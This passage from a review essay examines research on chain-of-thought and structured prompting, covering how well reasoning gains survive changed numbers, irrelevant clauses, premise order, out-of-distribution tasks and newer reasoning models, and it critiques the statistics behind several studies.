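*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identified a direction in a base model's activity associated with backtracking. Pushing the corresponding reasoning model's activity in that direction made it backtrack, but the same push did not have this effect on the base model. Something relevant to backtracking was evidently already represented in the base model, but only the reasoning model used it to change course.

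*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that base models can already carry out reasoning steps and that training teaches them when to do so. In its hybrid system, a base model writes the text while a classifier taken from a reasoning model decides when to push the base model towards a particular kind of step. If this recovers the reasoning model's performance, training mainly taught that model when to use each kind of step. The test somewhat favours the base model, though, because the researchers fitted the pushes to the reasoning model's wording. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training a single added vector in one layer could recover a substantial part of the gain from retraining the whole network. The change needed may therefore be small, but finding it still takes training.

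### Training deliberation back into quick answers

Developers can also use a prompt to produce good answers and then train the model to give those answers without the prompt. Ping Yu and colleagues did this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They ran methods such as rephrasing and System 2 Attention, which filters out irrelevant text, on questions without an answer key. They kept answers that were consistent across repeated runs and trained the model to produce them directly. This worked for both of these methods, but not for chains of thought on school arithmetic.

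The difference makes sense, because a model can learn to disregard a user's opinion without first rewriting the question to remove it, while a long calculation depends on written intermediate results. Training may build an operation that began as an instruction into the model's weights, but only if the model can carry it out without the written steps.

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025), Ziabari and colleagues trained models towards either System 1 (fast) or System 2 (slow) thinking. The System 2 models did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems, and the System 1 models did better on everyday knowledge. Models that blended the two styles changed gradually from one pattern to the other. The researchers had built these intermediate models to lie between the extremes, so a gradual change would be expected whether or not fast and slow thinking are ends of one scale.

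## Whether the gains survive a change of problem, wording or model

Researchers usually measure a prompt's gains on a few datasets, with one wording and a handful of models. People who adopt the prompt will use it on other problems and, within months, with another model. Most of the evidence on whether gains survive such changes concerns ordinary step-by-step prompting, because few researchers have tested structured prompts in the same way.

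### Calculation and everything else

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chains of thought and 56.1 without.

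Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. Reasoning in steps helped little or not at all on questions of everyday knowledge, such as where on a river you can catch water in an upright cup. On MMLU, the knowledge test, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This criterion is slightly circular, because a question can count as mathematical just because the model did a calculation in its response. One exception to the pattern was StrategyQA, whose questions are written to need several steps. Reasoning in steps helped 10 of the 14 models there.

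Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. A model first wrote a plan, either as a Python program or as logical formulas. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to a separate program that computed the answer. Writing a plan and then answering immediately didn't account for most of the gain. Working through the plan in writing did much better, and using the separate program usually did best.

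Structured prompts ask a model to clarify the goal, filter and decompose, which are all parts of planning. Better planning can help, since Zhou and colleagues' model solved almost all of the arithmetic problems it had failed after a person decomposed them. But a prompt that improves the plan will do little for a model that then gets the calculation wrong.

### Taller stacks of blocks

Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a solver moves blocks one at a time until they form a required arrangement. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, gave three models 261 such problems with 3 to 20 blocks. These are the percentages solved:

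| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Example that explains why each move is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Procedure for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Procedure for building one stack from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near GPT-4's rise to 59.3%. Their table doesn't support this, because the prompt with a procedure for any Blocksworld problem took GPT-4 to 51.3%, and Claude did better with that prompt than with the most specific one. Their evidence on stack height is stronger. The worked examples showed how to build small stacks, and accuracy fell sharply as the required stack grew, although the procedure stayed the same.

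GPT-4-Turbo had similar trouble on most of the other tasks tested. When it had to join the last letters of a list of words, worked examples raised accuracy from 10% to 51%, but the advantage disappeared on long lists. There, the model still produced the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The exception was tracking a coin through a series of flips, where accuracy stayed above 90% up to 30 flips.

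Stechly and colleagues tested whether an accumulation of small errors could explain this, using long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Every model they checked got all 118 possible operations of this kind right in isolation, yet accuracy on long expressions still fell. They conclude that the models had not learned the procedure. However, a model can correctly compute 9 − 6 = 3 and still pick the wrong part of a long expression to evaluate or miscopy the rest. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) points to this kind of failure in Blocksworld, where models increasingly lost track of where the blocks were as they carried out a plan.

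Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, solved about 98% of a standard set of Blocksworld problems without worked examples in the prompt. It solved about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 moves.

### New numbers and an irrelevant clause

A model may also do well on a famous dataset because it has seen the problems before. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. All models received eight worked examples with written steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

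| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The effect of new numbers is the least certain of these results. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of more than three percentage points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test. They concede that the drops are not significant under the two-sample test their critics prefer.

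No such explanation works for the last column. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some of the other added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well subtract the donations too. No people took the test, so we don't know how many would do this.

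Solved examples did little to help the models ignore irrelevant information. Llama 3 8B did no better after eight examples that each contained an irrelevant clause and a solution that ignored it. Eight solved versions of the same question without the clause didn't help several models either, although some weaker models improved a lot. Weston and Sukhbaatar had more success by making a model delete the distraction in a separate call.

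By late 2024, the best models had largely overcome the difficulty with new numbers and added conditions, but the irrelevant clause still lowered o1-preview's score by more than 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test direct answers, so their scores don't show whether the benefit of reasoning in steps had shrunk. A model that fell from 95% to 63% when reasoning in steps might still have scored much lower answering directly.

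### The order of the premises

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024), models had to prove conclusions from rules with made-up words, such as "If fum, then wozz". On proofs that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-Turbo got 96.5% right when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and between 76.0% and 84.5% when they appeared in other orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 30% to 2% or less. The models tended to apply the rules in the order given, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented a fact that made it apply.

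Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems. In one, Thomas withdraws 1,000 dollars in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. The last sentence before the question adds that he lost 10 bills on the way home, which happened before he spent anything. The answer is 240 bills, but the models they tested got the reordered problem wrong. The incorrect solution shown in the paper subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290.

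GPT-4-Turbo's score on these problems fell from 94.1% to 85.0% after the reordering. An arbitrary reordering would probably lower the score less, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail. A program generated the orders for the logic problems, so those results don't have this bias.

"Reorganization", the fourth operation in Kramer and Baumann's list, should help with this kind of problem. They tested it on GSM8K with the statements in their original order, where there was little to reorganise.

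### Letters outside the training data

Outsiders can't tell how far a test problem is from a commercial model's training data. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations: R replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and S moves the first letter to the end. Each problem asks for two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one. For R and then S, APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN.

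The models solved every problem that used a combination they had seen in training. Models trained on RR, RS and SR, but not SS, solved 0.01% of the SS problems. Models trained only on RS and tested on SR always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate string. For APPL, the correct intermediate string for SR is PPLA, but both orders end in CCYN, so a model can write NCCY, the intermediate string for RS, and still reach the right answer.

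Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Some of their tests are too harsh to support this. In the hardest ones, the operation S never appears in the training data, so no learner could work out what the symbol means. The failure on SS is more informative, but the models were trained on only three combinations, which did little to make them learn each operation separately. Further training on data that included about 0.015% SS examples was enough to fix the failure.

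Their theorem is also weaker than it looks. It bounds the average loss on test problems:

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If every test problem uses a combination absent from training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed $B$. The theorem is therefore consistent with the models failing on new combinations, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

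In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to generalising from such a task at all. Goedecke argues that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake. Goedecke adds that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that people also do badly outside their field.

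The current version of the paper partly answers the point about size. It reports similar results for models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B fine-tuned on the letter strings. The objection about the task remains, because training a large model on a narrow set of letter puzzles shows how that training generalises, which may be quite different from how the same model reasons in English.

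### Questions with a misleading twin

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests a subtler change, in which a new question closely resembles an old one but has the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether higher umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during monsoon season (no), and its twin asks whether monsoon season will cause both higher umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One twin is in the training data and the other is in the test, so a model that answers by resemblance gets the test question wrong. Wang, Zhu and Li fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B in different ways, so the experiment concerns training rather than prompts.

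| Causal structure | Trained on answers only | Trained with written steps | Written steps after irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, two effects | 52.4% | 89.2% | 69.9% |
| A chain of causes | 63.9% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Two causes, one effect | 65.5% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Written steps helped with all three structures. When the researchers put the same irrelevant passage before the steps, accuracy dropped by 16 points on average, and on chains it fell below that of the model trained on answers alone. A variant in which training gradually stopped rewarding the written steps lost only 9 points.

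The model trained on answers probably didn't rely on resemblance alone, since it would then have scored well below 50%. The written steps were also formulaic. One uses the same wording for any X, Y and Z: there is no directed path from X to Y, and adjusting for Z closes the backdoor between them. A model can learn to pick the right sentence from a small set and get the answer from it.

### Examples with bad reasoning

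If worked examples teach a model to reason, examples with bad reasoning should hurt its performance. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution also reaches 39, but it takes the 10 extra chocolates the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6.

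| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers without steps | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Valid steps in shuffled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

According to the paper, invalid examples achieved over 80% of the performance of valid ones. They kept 73% of the gain that valid examples gave over examples without steps. When the model reached a correct answer after seeing invalid examples, its reasoning was nearly always valid, so it can't have learned the logic from them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had the ability and the examples showed it what kind of text to write, namely steps about the question in a sensible order.

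Later models depended even less on valid examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid steps in the examples barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, where ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 89.5% with invalid steps. Stechly and colleagues found the same with GPT-4-Turbo on coin flips (96.8% with incorrect examples, 98.9% with correct ones) and last letters (48.2% and 51.1%).

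The specific numbers in the worked examples hardly matter. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, replaced them with Greek letters, so that an example ended in "α + λ = π". The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM solved 25.7% of GSM8K problems with these examples, 27.4% with real numbers, and 10.1% when the examples had no steps. Deleting the numbers removed the gain. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the exact symbols are mostly immaterial, but this is too strong for their questions about dates, where replacing each date with the word DATE lost more than half of the gain from the steps.

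If a model can benefit from an example with faulty logic, it can presumably also benefit from a structured prompt whose labels don't match its instructions, as in the arithmetic version of cognitive prompting.

### How to isolate an operation

Javadov and colleagues removed NeuReasoner's lenses one at a time but put nothing in their place. A better test of Kramer and Baumann's prompt would replace an operation with a neutral instruction of the same length, such as "Step 3: continue working on the problem." The model would still write eight sections. The effect of operation $i$ is then

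$$\Delta_i=\text{accuracy}(\text{full prompt})-\text{accuracy}(\text{operation } i \text{ replaced})$$

The answers also need to be about equally long, because a vague instruction may produce less text. If the operations run as separate calls, both versions need the same number of calls, the same information passed between calls and the same access to Python. The researchers should spend as much effort on the control's wording as on the original's, using problems kept out of the final test.

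To test the effect of the labels alone, researchers could replace "decomposition" and "abstraction" with "Step 2" and "Step 6". If accuracy stays the same, the psychological terms don't contribute to it.

The choice of problems also matters, because filtering should help when the rolls problem mentions 20 teachers and make no difference when it doesn't. A gain that appears only on problems that call for the operation is much better evidence that the operation works than a higher average, which any change in the text might produce.

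Such tests need many problems. Suppose two prompts give different results, one right and one wrong, on a share $d$ of $n$ problems. If the true difference in accuracy is small, its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, researchers need about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and a difference of two points, the required sample is 1,960 problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an experiment that uses each of them once will often miss an effect of the size that cognitive prompting is supposed to have.

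### Models that already reason

Asking for steps has become less valuable as models have learned to write them unprompted. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each per prompt. With ordinary models of 2024 and early 2025, asking for steps usually raised average accuracy compared with asking for a direct answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, about 13 points. But asking for steps also made answers more variable, and some models occasionally missed questions they had otherwise always got right. Much of the benefit disappeared when asking for steps was compared with giving no instruction at all.

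Reasoning models gained little. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. The questions were all multiple-choice science questions, so the study doesn't cover planning or long calculations.

This agrees with developers' advice from the same year, which was close to the opposite of giving a model a list of eight operations. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommended short, direct prompts and called "think step by step" unnecessary, since the models reason anyway. Anthropic suggested starting with a general instruction to think deeply about the task, and adding more specific guidance only after reading the model's thinking to see where it went wrong.

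DeepSeek reported that worked examples consistently lowered R1's performance and advised users to describe the problem without them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) attributes such losses partly to models copying from the examples. In its illustration, a solved problem and a new question about divisibility by 22 both involve the digits 1 to 8. The solved problem splits the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model carries this over to the new question and concludes that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18.

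The illustration is less of a failure than it seems, because the statement the model borrowed is true. If the number uses each digit once, the digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 forces both sums to be 18. But the model didn't derive the statement, and it still needed an even last digit. The paper also describes the reverse problem, in which the model fails to apply a useful insight from an example.

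More specific structure can still help a recent model, at least on some tasks. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduces TRACE, a prompt for questions about videos of rooms. Before answering, the model writes a coordinate system for the room, the camera's path, and a list of objects with estimated positions. The table shows the change in VSI-Bench score, in points, compared with answering directly.

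| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.0 | −6.5 | −2.3 |
| Exploring several lines of reasoning | +6.3 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Least-to-most | +6.9 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| Rough map of the room | +7.1 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| TRACE | +7.5 | +3.1 | +1.6 |

Only TRACE helped all three models. The other prompts helped only some models, as did cognitive prompting and Li and colleagues' guidance. Much of Qwen's loss with a chain of thought came from questions on estimating the size of objects, where its score fell from 49.3 to 16.3.

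TRACE's gains shrank more when the problem changed than when the model changed. On OST-Bench, which also asks about indoor scenes but reveals them gradually over several rounds of dialogue, TRACE raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 1.2 points on 1,396 questions, which is about one standard error.
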